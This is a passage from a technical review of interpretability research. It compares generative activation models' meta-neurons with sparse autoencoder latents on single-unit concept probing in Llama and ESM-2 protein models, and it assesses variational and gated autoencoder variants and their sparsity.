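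To test this, they used validation data to pick the best of several standard probing methods for each task, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. With mislabeled data, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations, and the SAE probe did worse on average. These SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents each, so the results concern what the whole code contains more than how pure its units are. The results agree with the all-unit scores that Luo and colleagues report, which makes it less likely that a fault in one team's probing method explains the SAE's low scores.

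They also found that an SAE's width hardly mattered for probing, but that SAEs with more active latents made better probes. This suggests that the SAEs in the GLP comparison could have done better. Luo and colleagues used one SAE per language model, trained by other researchers, and did not vary its L0 (the average number of active latents). Their SAE for Llama8B came from a public collection called Llama Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE of about the same width from that collection, with an L0 of 55. The SAE for Llama1B came from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who put the best L0 for that model at around 200. If the Llama8B SAE also had an L0 near 55, a less sparse one might have narrowed the gap with the GLP. That would only weakly support the view that sparsity separates concepts, because the improvement would come from relaxing the sparsity constraint.

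A newer type of SAE would probably not have made much difference. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE architectures on Gemma-2-2B and found that the more recent ones did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Reading only the last token may also hurt SAEs more than GLPs. A baseball latent may fire on "inning" but not on the period that ends the sentence, and a latent that is off for two examples can't rank one above the other. A latent that fired on only 40% of the positive examples and no negative ones would score 0.70, the SAE's average on Llama1B. Meta-neurons are almost never exactly zero, so they can carry weak information about earlier text.

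Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of token matters. On 60 of the tasks, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% against better baselines that also used the whole prompt. The SAE probes used 128 latents each. Repeating the single-unit comparison with each unit's highest value in the prompt would show how much of the GLP's lead depends on the last token.

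### What the winning units respond to

Some of the tasks can be solved without the concept they are named after. On three tasks about news topics, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that scored about 0.99, apparently by tracking prompt length. On a task that separates AI-written from human text, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation scored 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. Meta-neurons could score well in the same way, and a method with more units has more chances to include a good length detector.

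Testing a unit on different data can reveal such shortcuts, or show that the unit is narrower than it looks. The best SAE latent for "living room" had a nearly perfect AUC on English sentences, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Luo and colleagues don't report a similar test for meta-neurons.

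Luo and colleagues show the texts that most strongly activate a few winning meta-neurons. The baseball unit, with an AUC of 0.99, responds to reports about baseball. The unit for contradictions between two sentences has an AUC of 0.74, and its top examples include a writer who loves yellow except as pollen on the driveway ("Not so much"). That is a change of attitude within one text, which is a looser idea than logical contradiction. For entailment, the top examples on the project page include web pages that ask what the "bean protocol" or soil stabilisation is and then answer. The contradiction and entailment units seem to track something consistent, but their task names don't describe it well.

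In a summary for the ICML conference, Luo and colleagues write that the GLP's versions of a language model's signals "respond more sharply to specific concepts". The AUCs are not enough to support this as a claim about purity.

### The number of units to choose from

Luo and colleagues don't think the number of units explains the GLP's lead, since the GLP had more units than the SAE on Llama1B but fewer on Llama8B. This is a good argument for the comparison with SAEs, and the finding that SAE width hardly affects probing supports it.

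It's less convincing for the comparison with Llama's own activations. The layer output of Llama1B has only 2,048 coordinates. If they are more or less arbitrary directions, the score of 0.77 is roughly what the best of 2,048 arbitrary directions can do. We can estimate what a larger pool of such directions would score. If a unit's values follow a bell curve with the same spread in both classes, its AUC is

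$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is proportional to the distance between the class averages. An AUC of 0.77 corresponds to $s = 0.74$. If $s$ itself follows a bell curve across arbitrary directions, the best of 196,608 (the number of meta-neurons for Llama1B) will have a value about 1.3 times as high as the best of 2,048, or 0.96. This gives an AUC of 0.83, almost as high as the GLP's 0.84.

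| Units | Number | Estimate for arbitrary directions | Actual AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama1B, MLP neurons | 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama1B, SAE latents | 16,384 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Llama1B, meta-neurons | 196,608 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Llama8B, MLP neurons | 14,336 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Llama8B, meta-neurons | 98,304 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The Llama8B estimates start from 0.77, the score of that model's 4,096 coordinates. All these estimates are probably too high, because the calculation treats the tasks as equally difficult and the units as independent. They show that the GLP's lead over Llama1B's neurons could come from its larger pool, though they don't prove that it does. On Llama8B, the meta-neurons score well above the estimate, which is better evidence that they contain something a random collection of directions would lack.

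Only the SAE scores well below the estimate. Learned directions may add little to an SAE's single-latent scores, as results from Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs suggest. If so, the threshold, which sets a latent to zero on most inputs, may lower the SAE's score on this test by more than the learned directions raise it.

On Llama1B, one could easily control for pool size by comparing the MLP's neurons with the meta-neurons of a single GLP block, since each of the 24 blocks has 8,192 meta-neurons, the same number as the MLP has neurons. A middle block would be a sensible choice, because the middle blocks had the most winning units in the GLP for Llama8B.

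### How the scores change with training

Comparing GLPs with one another tells us more about the objective than comparing them with SAEs, because fewer things differ. Luo and colleagues measured the loss and the single-unit scores of their four Llama1B GLPs at many points during training. The lowest loss that the GLPs reached with a given amount of compute follows the curve

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169},$$

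where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training activations. For the largest GLP, $C$ is about $2\times10^{19}$ and the curve gives a loss of 0.76. A model that always predicted a velocity of zero would have a loss of 2, and the best linear prediction that treats each coordinate separately would have a loss of about 1.57. The GLP has therefore learned a lot about how the coordinates vary together.

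As the loss falls, the average AUC of the best meta-neurons rises. The trend is clearest at a noise level of $t = 0.5$, where the activation and the noise have equal weight in the GLP's input. It is less clear at $t = 0.1$, where the activation has nine times the weight of the noise, although this is the level at which the GLP outperformed the SAE. Luo and colleagues suspect that noisier inputs separate good GLPs from poor ones because they make it harder for the network to identify which concepts are present.

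This is the strongest link between the likelihood objective and single-concept units. The training data, block design and kind of unit are the same throughout. Within one training run, the numbers of parameters and units are also fixed, so neither can explain why the scores improve.

But a lower loss always came with more compute. If the same stack of blocks were trained on some other objective, it would also get better at that objective with more training, and its units might improve just as much. GLPs of different sizes also differ in their number of meta-neurons, from 24,576 in the smallest to 196,608 in the largest. Luo and colleagues kept one candidate per block for this experiment, so they used validation to choose among 3 units in the smallest GLP and 24 in the largest.

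The way they chose the candidates may also exaggerate the trend. They "anchor at the last checkpoint" of training. If this means they picked each unit there and then scored the same unit at earlier checkpoints, the score would tend to rise even if each earlier version of the GLP had a different unit that scored as well as the chosen one does at the end.

All-unit probe scores rise with compute too, and this trend is also cleaner at $t = 0.5$. A better denoiser removes more noise from its hidden units, which makes concepts easier to read from them whether or not each concept is in a single unit. The single-unit score would have to rise faster than the all-unit score to show that concepts become more concentrated.

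### Reconstruction and steering

Luo and colleagues also used their GLPs to rebuild and edit activations. The GLP reconstructed activations better than the SAE, even though it started from activations that were half noise. This advantage held on the instruction-tuned version of Llama8B, on which neither had been trained, where the GLP raised the language model's loss by 0.09 and the SAE by 0.22. Luo and colleagues attribute the advantage to the SAE giving up accuracy for sparsity, which fits the SAE's lower all-unit probing scores. However, an activation that is half noise still consists of 4,096 graded numbers and may hold more information than a short list of active latents, and nobody has compared the two methods with the amount of information matched. An SAE with more active latents would also reconstruct better, so the result shows the accuracy lost at a particular level of sparsity.

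The steering experiments are less relevant to sparsity. To steer a language model, researchers add the direction for a concept to its activations, but adding too much produces activations unlike any real ones and makes the text incoherent. To fix this, Luo and colleagues added noise to the steered activations and then denoised them with the GLP. In one example with Llama8B, a sentence about government plans originally ended in a long row of zeros, but after this correction it ended by describing a new railway line.

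For 500 directions from the SAE's decoder, the repair improved the balance between expressing the concept and writing fluently, as judged by a language model. It did the same for directions computed as differences between average activations, which don't involve sparsity. So the GLP can repair large linear edits in general. The repair uses the GLP's output, and the experiments don't depend on what its individual units represent.

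### Missing controls

The SAEs and the GLPs differ in depth, gating and size, and other teams trained the SAEs with their own data and settings. Luo and colleagues also tuned the GLP's noise level but not the SAEs' L0. This tuning probably affects the comparison very little, whereas depth and size could matter a lot.

The simplest control is a GLP with random weights. Luo and colleagues' results don't rule out that it would score close to the trained GLP on Llama1B, where 196,608 arbitrary directions might already reach about 0.83. The rise in scores during training makes this less likely, but the rise is clearest at the higher noise level, and an untrained GLP would also pass on more of the noise. Testing an untrained GLP on inputs at $t = 0.1$ would give a proper baseline for the 0.84 and take only a few hours, since the model needs no training.

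Training the same network on plain reconstruction would test the objective more directly, but the network could reconstruct a clean activation perfectly by copying it, without using its hidden units. This is possible because the GLP's running vector is wider than the activation and each block only adds to it. To prevent copying, researchers would have to narrow one layer or damage the input in a different way from the GLP's training, for instance by deleting some coordinates. Deleting coordinates also forces the network to infer what is missing, so if its units turned out as good as the GLP's, the benefit would seem to come from filling in missing information in general rather than from fitting the whole distribution.

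No published work seems to include either control or to repeat the Llama comparison with SAEs of different L0. The closest thing to a replication is Hinjos and Urcelay's study of protein language models, which also used SAEs trained by another team.

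## Single-unit probing in protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model is a transformer that treats each amino acid in the chain (a *residue*) as a token. ESM-2, a widely used family of these models, is trained to predict hidden residues from the ones on both sides, without any labels for what the parts of a protein do.

Biologists have recorded much of this information separately. UniProt is a public database of protein sequences. In its reviewed part, Swiss-Prot, expert curators add and evaluate the functional information in every record (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*). Many annotations give exact positions, such as the residues that make up a domain, so researchers have hundreds of concepts with a label for every token.

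In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2 and matched their latents to these annotations. Hinjos and Urcelay trained GLPs on two ESM-2 models and compared them with the InterPLM project's released SAEs for the same layers. The smaller ESM-2 model has 8 million parameters and activations with 320 dimensions, and the larger has 650 million parameters and activations with 1,280 dimensions. Each GLP has 24 blocks and is larger than its base network, with 80 million parameters for the 8M model and 1.28 billion for the 650M model.

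They fixed a list of 110 annotations before probing. Of these, 92 are domains or motifs, meaning stretches of protein with a recognizable structure or function. The others include chemical modifications, helices and active sites. They used cross-validation to choose the best unit for each annotation, much as Luo and colleagues had done, and scored it on proteins left out of the training data for both the probes and the GLP. The negative residues came from the same proteins as the positive ones, so a unit couldn't score well just by distinguishing one protein from another.

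They also tested ten numerical properties of whole proteins, such as molecular weight and hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water). They averaged each unit's activation over all the residues in a protein and measured the rank correlation between that average and each property.

| Units | 8M, AUC | 650M, AUC | 8M, correlation | 650M, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-neurons | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.555 |
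| SAE latents | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| Feedforward (MLP) neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Residual stream | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.478 | 0.373 |

The meta-neurons had the highest average AUC on both models. On the 650M model, the best meta-neuron beat the best SAE latent on 105 of the 110 concepts, the best feedforward neuron on 109, and the best residual-stream coordinate on 102. On the 8M model, the counts were 104, 92 and 106, in the same order. Hinjos and Urcelay report an average margin over the SAE of 0.058 at 8M and 0.048 at 650M, but the 650M averages in their results differ by 0.060. With either figure, the margin was about the same on a model 80 times larger.

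The 110 concepts are not independent. They include four numbered copies of one calcium-binding domain and eight kinds of zinc finger, so the p-values (below $10^{-17}$ on the 650M model) overstate the evidence. But a lead on 105 of the 110 would be convincing even if the concepts amounted to only a few dozen independent ones.

The GLP's lead did not extend to whole-protein properties on the 650M model, where SAE latents did better on five, meta-neurons did better on four, and one was a tie. One possible reason is that averaging over a protein turns a latent that is usually zero into a graded measure of how often it fires, so the zeros hurt its performance less. This can't be the whole explanation, because the GLP still led on these properties on the 8M model.

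### Narrow latents and long domains

Simon and Zou found a large advantage for SAEs on the 8M model. SAE latents in a single layer matched up to 143 Swiss-Prot concepts, while the layer's own coordinates matched at most 15. In the later study, SAE latents from the same project scored only slightly higher than the coordinates, at 0.845 to 0.833. The results most likely differ because the two teams measured different things.

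Simon and Zou scored units by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with an adjustment for long domains. They count precision per residue but recall per domain, so a latent gets full credit for a domain if it fires anywhere inside it. One of their latents shows how much this matters. It fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long, and nowhere else in the test set. Its recall per residue is 0.011, and its recall per domain is 1, so its adjusted F1 is perfect. Its AUC over residues would be only

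$$\frac{0.011 + 1}{2} \approx 0.51,$$

which is almost the same as guessing.

This is an extreme case of a pure unit with a poor AUC. Some SAE latents may score low here only because they cover part of a domain, so the GLP's lead doesn't show that its units are purer. Hinjos and Urcelay did not calculate the adjusted F1 for all their concepts, and they acknowledge that it might change the ranking. Calculating it would probably be more informative than another AUC comparison, because it could show how often the winning meta-neurons respond to something other than the concept.

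Chemical modifications offer a partial check because each affects a single residue, which an SAE can't divide among several latents. On the 8M model, the meta-neurons led the SAE by only 0.014 on the nine chemical concepts, versus 0.061 on domains and motifs. The meta-neurons and the SAE tied on two modifications of the amino acid lysine.

This fits the idea that SAEs lose mainly because they cover long domains in pieces, but the chemical concepts are also unusually easy. Lysine makes up about 6% of residues, so a unit that fired on every lysine, modified or not, would have an AUC of about 0.97. The scores on the two lysine modifications were 0.958 and 0.977. Hinjos and Urcelay left out amino-acid identity because it is trivial to decode, but some of the concepts they kept require little more than identifying the amino acid.

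### The joint-probe test

Hinjos and Urcelay tested whether the SAE had lost the concepts on which the GLP beat it or had spread them over several latents. For each concept, they ranked the SAE's latents by the difference in average value between positive and negative residues, trained joint probes on the top 2, 5, 10 and 20, and recorded the smallest number of latents whose probe matched the AUC of the single meta-neuron.

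| Latents needed to match the meta-neuron | 8M | 650M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 12 |
| More than 20, or never | 10 | 4 |
| Concepts tested | 104 | 105 |

A probe on the SAE can usually match the meta-neuron, but it needs several latents to do so, typically 10 for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one. Most of the failures were narrow, with a median shortfall of about 0.004.

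The largest shortfall was 0.171, for residues that accept a proton in an enzyme's active site, on the 8M model. The meta-neuron scored 0.803, so the joint probe must have scored about 0.63, which is worse than the best single SAE latent (0.715). The ranking had evidently left that latent out of the top 20, so the shortfall reflects how the latents were chosen more than what the SAE had lost. A better way of choosing latents might also find smaller sets that work, so the numbers in the table may be too high.

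The protein kinase domain, found in enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, is an example of a concept spread over several SAE latents. On the 650M model, the best meta-neuron for this domain had an AUC of 0.993, and the best single SAE latent had 0.786. A latent that never fired outside the domain would score 0.786 if it fired on 57% of the residues inside it, and would have to fire on almost 99% of them to score 0.993. Joint probes on 2 and 5 latents did not close the gap, but a probe on 10 did. On the 8M model, the gap was smaller (0.960 against 0.934), and 5 latents closed it.

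Simon and Zou examined a group of related kinase latents in the 8M model and found that they fire on different parts of the domain. One fires on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, where the reaction takes place, and others fire on different regions near the loop. This is a spatial version of feature splitting, and an L1 penalty encourages it as it does other feature splitting. It also seems to be common, since a single layer had up to 2,548 latents that matched a concept, but these covered at most 143 distinct concepts.

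The kinase domain also weakens the claim that the GLP is what concentrates concepts in single units. One coordinate of the 650M model's residual stream scored 0.984 for it without any activation model. The base network had already put this concept almost entirely on one axis, and the SAE spread it out. Most concepts aren't like this, since the GLP scored 0.06 higher than the best coordinate on average. But the SAE's average score only matched that of the best coordinate, even though the SAE had eight times as many units.

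Hinjos and Urcelay also used linear regression to predict each winning meta-neuron's value from all 10,240 SAE latents. The median $R^2$ on new data was 0.76 for the 8M model and 0.73 for the 650M model, so a weighted sum of SAE latents explains most of the variance in a typical winning meta-neuron. Some of the remaining variance may come from the noise that the GLP needs in its input, which the SAE never receives. The SAE can represent a concept even when $R^2$ is low. For the SH2 domain on the 8M model, $R^2$ was only 0.17, yet 10 latents predicted the domain as well as the meta-neuron did.

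This is good evidence that the GLP's advantage on these concepts comes mostly from how it arranges information and not from extra information. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in particular, because the same test on sets of residual-stream coordinates might give similar numbers. Almost any representation that preserves the activation would contain the concept somewhere. If 10 coordinates usually matched the meta-neuron too, the SAE would store these concepts no more compactly than the raw activation does.

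### Confounds removed and kept

Protein data avoid several problems with the Llama comparison. Each label applies to a particular residue, and the probe uses the activation at that residue, so a latent is no longer marked down for firing a few tokens before the probed position. Taking negatives from the same proteins rules out shortcuts like prompt length. The GLPs also had no advantage in data. The 8M model's SAE was trained on about a billion activations and its GLP on 500 million, both from random samples of the same protein database.

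The SAEs were also better chosen, at least for the 8M model. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer with different learning rates and L1 penalties, then kept the one whose best latents matched Swiss-Prot concepts most closely. The Llama SAEs were not tuned this way for the test. However, Simon and Zou selected by a version of their adjusted F1, which gives full credit to narrow latents, so another of the 20 might have had a higher AUC. Hinjos and Urcelay did not vary the sparsity themselves.

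The type of SAE might have little effect on how many concepts its latents match. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares top-k SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct activations from smaller, nested sets of their latents. On an ESM-2 model with 3 billion parameters, each type matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. On the 8M model, the top-k SAE matched 95 and the Matryoshka SAE 72. The size of the base network mattered far more than the type of SAE. All four SAEs had 100 active latents, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of sparsity level.

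Pool size is a bigger problem here than it was for Llama, because the GLP had the larger pool of units on both base networks. The protein GLPs have 30,720 and 122,880 meta-neurons, while each SAE has 10,240 latents. Hinjos and Urcelay also read every meta-neuron at three noise levels and used cross-validation to choose among the readings, so the GLP had 9 times as many candidates as the SAE on the 8M network and 36 times as many on the 650M network.

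The rough calculation for arbitrary directions in the Llama section also applies here, starting from the scores of the residual-stream coordinates. With one candidate per meta-neuron, it gives about 0.92 for the 8M model and 0.94 for the 650M model, slightly above the GLPs' actual scores. These estimates are probably too high, as they were for Llama, but pool size could still explain the GLP's lead over the residual stream. It is a less convincing explanation of the lead over the SAE, because the GLP's relative advantage in number of candidates quadrupled between the two models while its margin over the SAE hardly changed.

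The study does not control for differences in depth, gating and parameter count, and it includes neither an untrained GLP nor the same network trained on another objective. As a control on the base network, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of the 8M model and trained new SAEs on it. These SAEs had hundreds of latents for individual amino acids but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The Swiss-Prot annotations are therefore a good test of whether a unit reflects something the base network learned, and they would be a good test for an untrained GLP as well.

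Hinjos and Urcelay also did not check whether single-unit scores rise as a GLP's loss falls. In Llama, that trend was the best evidence for the likelihood objective. They trained 12 GLPs of different depths and on different amounts of data, but probed only the deepest for each base network. The results for those two are slight evidence against a close link between fit and single-unit scores. The GLP for the 650M model had the worse fit, with a Fréchet distance 3.9 times that between two real samples, compared with 2.4 times for the 8M model's GLP, but its lead over the SAE was no smaller.

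### Steering proteins

Hinjos and Urcelay also used the 8M model's GLP to repair steered activations, as Luo and colleagues had done with text. They steered towards higher or lower hydrophobicity, electric charge and instability. In each of 30 rounds, they hid a random 10% of a protein's residues, added the steering direction to the activations at those positions, and used ESM-2 to predict the hidden residues, with or without the GLP's correction.

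The correction made steering much more effective. When the steering vector was about a quarter as long as a typical activation, the upward and downward runs for hydrophobicity ended 3.5 standard deviations apart with the correction and 0.2 without it. But even without steering, the correction made proteins more hydrophobic, whether they started out hydrophilic or hydrophobic. Comparing upward with downward runs largely cancels this bias.

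One pass of the GLP brought a strongly steered activation most of the way back to normal, as measured by the GLP's own loss. But after ESM-2 turned the corrected activations into residues and reread the finished protein, the new activations were no more typical than those from uncorrected runs. The proteins also looked less likely to fold. Even with neither steering nor correction, a standard 0-to-1 confidence score for the predicted structure fell from 0.37–0.65 to 0.23–0.32. The drop seems to come from the amount of rewriting, since 30 rounds replace about 96% of the residues at least once. A decoder that made only a few dozen substitutions kept more of the structure but steered weakly.

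The experiment that failed to produce zinc fingers also involved fixing the values of SAE latents for three other structural concepts. Only helices increased reliably, and fixing the latent wasn't necessary for that. The share of residues in helices was 54% with neither the latent fixed nor the GLP's correction applied, 73% with only the latent fixed at the top of its normal range, 77% with only the correction, and 78% with both.

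## Experiments that change the objective within an autoencoder

Several other studies keep an ordinary autoencoder and change only its loss or the noise that enters it, which holds more of the architecture fixed than the GLP comparisons do. They include almost no concept probing, so we learn more from them about when units become sparse than about what the units mean.

### The variational autoencoder

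A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) comes closer to the true likelihood than an SAE, which scores only one code per activation. The VAE's encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent, then draws the latent's value at random:

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from this noisy code. The loss is

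$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian prior. If the decoder's noise is Gaussian with variance $\gamma$, the left-hand term is the squared error divided by $2\gamma$, plus a term that depends only on $\gamma$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. The loss is never below $-\log p(x)$, and equals it only when the encoder's distribution is the exact posterior. Training a VAE therefore raises a lower bound on the likelihood.

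Factor analysis also has a Gaussian prior, but its axes can rotate freely, unlike a VAE's, because the VAE's encoder treats the latents as independent given the activation. With a linear decoder, this is accurate only if the decoder's columns are perpendicular. In the earlier example, one factor moved the first coordinate by 2 and the other moved the second by 1. With decoder noise of variance 1, the 45-degree rotation leaves the true likelihood unchanged but raises the VAE's loss by 0.10. The loss is lowest for the axes that principal component analysis would find, which have no particular reason to match concepts.

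The KL term also makes the code sparse. For one latent it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right),$$

which is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The latent is then pure noise, and the decoder has to ignore it. A latent with a standard deviation of 0.1 costs at least 1.8, whatever its value. As $\gamma$ shrinks, each active latent costs about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\gamma)$, so the KL term acts roughly like a count of the active latents. A likelihood bound can thus produce a sparse code without a sparsity penalty or a sparse prior.

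It is the wrong kind of sparsity for rare concepts, though, as Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, explain. With a linear decoder $W$ whose columns are $w_j$, the average squared error is

$$\lVert x - W\mu\rVert^2 + \sum_j \sigma_j^2 \lVert w_j\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose one latent stands for baseball. On a token unrelated to baseball, switching the latent off means setting $\sigma_j$ to 1, which adds the full squared length of its column to the error. Keeping it precise instead adds at least 1.8 to the loss on every such token. Neither is worthwhile for a concept that appears once in a thousand tokens, so training tends to shrink the column to zero and lose the concept. Unlike an SAE, which can use different latents for each input, the VAE ends up using the same ones for all of them.

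A nonlinear decoder could in principle reserve a few latents to indicate which of the others to read. Lu and colleagues argue that this scheme is hard to learn and that a decoder flexible enough to use it could also overfit.

### VAEase

Lu and colleagues fix the problem by changing what the decoder receives. Their hybrid, VAEase, multiplies each sampled latent by a gate:

$$\tilde z_j = (1 - \sigma_j)\, z_j .$$

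When a latent is off, $\sigma_j$ is close to 1 and the gate blocks the noise. When the latent is on, $\sigma_j$ is close to 0 and its value passes through almost unchanged. The decoder therefore no longer needs to shrink a latent's column to zero just because that latent is off for most inputs. The change adds no parameters to the VAE, and the loss needs no sparsity coefficient.

But it also weakens the link to likelihood, because the decoder now depends on $\sigma$, which the encoder computes from the activation itself. The loss therefore no longer bounds the probability of the activation under a model that starts from the prior alone. Lu and colleagues present VAEase as a method for sparse coding, not as a generative model.

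The main theorem about VAEase concerns data that lie on several manifolds of different dimensions. As the decoder variance goes to zero, the best VAEase solution's reconstruction error also goes to zero, and at almost every point the solution uses exactly as many active latents as that point's manifold has dimensions. For some such data sets, the best VAE solution can't do this.

The theorem requires at least as many latents as the sum of the manifolds' dimensions. This is unrealistic if activations are sums of a few concepts from a long list. Choosing three concepts from 1,000 gives about 166 million combinations. If each combination is a separate three-dimensional manifold, the theorem requires almost 500 million latents. The theorem also doesn't specify which axes the latents follow within a manifold, so it doesn't show that each latent is a concept. In this respect, VAEase resembles the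 block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues.

Lu and colleagues tested the theory on 500,000 points spread over three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. They then trained the same methods on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model with 512 dimensions. The SAEs and VAE in the table below are their own baselines, and they tuned the SAEs to roughly match the VAE's reconstruction error.

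| Method | Active latents per subspace (true value 4, 4, 4) | Pythia, error | Pythia, active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE, log penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| SAE, top-k | 10, 10, 7 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 39.5 | 22.5 |

The VAE used 13 latents for each subspace, close to the 12 dimensions of all three combined, as the argument about fixed latents implies. The top-k SAE could activate only four latents per point, but it used different sets at different points of the same subspace, up to 10 latents in all. This dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama, occurs here on flat subspaces. VAEase also came closest to the true dimensions on a harder test with four curved manifolds. It used 5, 5, 11 and 11 latents for manifolds of 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, while the L1 SAE used between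 20 and 39.

On Pythia, VAEase had both the lowest error and the fewest active latents, so its greater sparsity didn't make it less accurate. The same was true on embeddings of Yelp reviews, where it had an error of 0.187 with 16.7 active latents, compared with 0.217 with 30 for the top-k SAE. This is good evidence that an L1 penalty and a top-k rule are not the most efficient ways to get a sparse code.

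Lu and colleagues counted the active latents on Pythia but did not examine what they respond to, so the result is not evidence that the latents are purer. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello showed with their toy model that merging concepts that often occur together can lower the error for the same number of latents. VAEase might have found better directions or merged more concepts, and the error and the number of active latents can't show which. Its encoder also computes $\sigma_j$ separately from $\mu_j$, so it can turn a latent on or off independently of the latent's value. A standard SAE uses one projection for both, and some of the improvement may come from this difference in architecture.

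Lu and colleagues also compared VAEase with diffusion models on artificial digits. They generated each digit from 16 random numbers, so the images had at most 16 true dimensions. VAEase used 14.9 active latents on average, while two published methods for estimating the dimension from a trained diffusion model gave 106 and 170. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model is like a VAE with many layers of latents and an encoder that only adds noise, so it has no sparse code to count. The result concerns how well one can extract a dimension from a diffusion model's output, and has little bearing on its hidden units.

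### Noise before a top-k rule

Other researchers have tried to add a VAE's noise to an SAE while keeping the top-k rule. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, which they revised in November 2026, tested this combination, the variational SAE. They hoped that noise would reduce feature splitting. A latent whose mean varies across tokens with variance $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$ can carry at most about

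$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

units of information (in nats). With this limited capacity, the model should stop making fine distinctions between nearly identical latents, and learn more general ones.

The training data were residual stream activations from a small one-layer language model with 512 dimensions. The autoencoders had 2,048 latents, of which 256 were active at a time. Most configurations were trained with 13 random seeds, which makes even small differences easy to detect.

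The released code for variational SAEs fixes every standard deviation at 1 and never samples. The KL term then reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu\rVert_2^2,$$

and the model is just a top-k SAE with an L2 penalty. Baker and Li confirmed this by training both. The two differed at first, but after matching five details, such as how the decoder's weights are initialized, the difference in explained variance was only 0.0003.

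An L2 penalty slightly favors spreading a concept across several latents over putting it in one. If the penalty on a latent of size $c$ is $c^2$, two latents with the same direction and half the size have a total penalty of only $c^2/2$. This fits the usage figures, in which 75% of latents in the ordinary top-k SAE were active on fewer than 1.25% of tokens, but almost none were with the L2 penalty. A latent for baseball should be active on far fewer than 1.25% of tokens, so the penalized SAE probably had few latents for rare concepts.

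Sampling made reconstruction much worse. The ordinary top-k SAE explained 0.900 of the variance, compared with 0.329 for the variational SAE with learned standard deviations. Removing the KL term raised the variational SAE's figure only to 0.351. Baker and Li therefore attribute 96% of the lost accuracy to sampling and 4% to the KL term.

The problem is that the noise enters before the top-k rule selects the latents. In a trained SAE without noise, the 256th and 257th largest values typically differed by 0.0001, while the smallest noise the model allows has a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise therefore changes which latents near the cutoff are selected on every pass. It also causes latents that carry no signal to be selected. If all 2,048 latents were pure noise, the largest 256 would be those more than about 1.5 standard deviations from zero, so a real signal weaker than this would usually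 be excluded in favor of noise.

Baker and Li measured the effect of the noise by encoding the same token twice. In one trained model, the two sets of selected latents had an overlap of 0.109 (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one), compared with 0.067 for random sets. Only 29% of the selected latents would have been selected without noise, and 24% had a mean of exactly zero. Reconstruction and overlap both improved as the noise decreased, and at the lowest noise level the model explained 0.749 of the variance.

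That last figure suggests that training itself also went wrong. Without the KL term, nothing in the loss keeps the latents noisy, and the model could have lowered its noise enough to explain about 0.75 of the variance, but it explained only 0.351. So the result is stronger evidence of how hard it is to train through a noisy top-k rule than of what a likelihood objective would favor.

Replacing the top-k rule with JumpReLU's learned thresholds made the selection much more stable, with an overlap of about 0.71. Explained variance was still lower with noise (0.785) than without it (0.921), and the noisiest models were far from their sparsity target. Noise therefore does other damage besides scrambling the selection.

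The contrast with VAEase makes sense because, in a variational SAE, noise from inactive latents competes with real signals for a place among the top 256. VAEase has no such competition, and its gate removes most of the noise from an inactive latent. Baker and Li suggest similar remedies, such as a prior that puts some probability on exactly zero. They tested only one small model at one layer, and 256 active latents out of 2,048 is unusually dense. With fewer active latents, the cutoff would fall among larger and more widely spaced values, which might reduce the scrambling.

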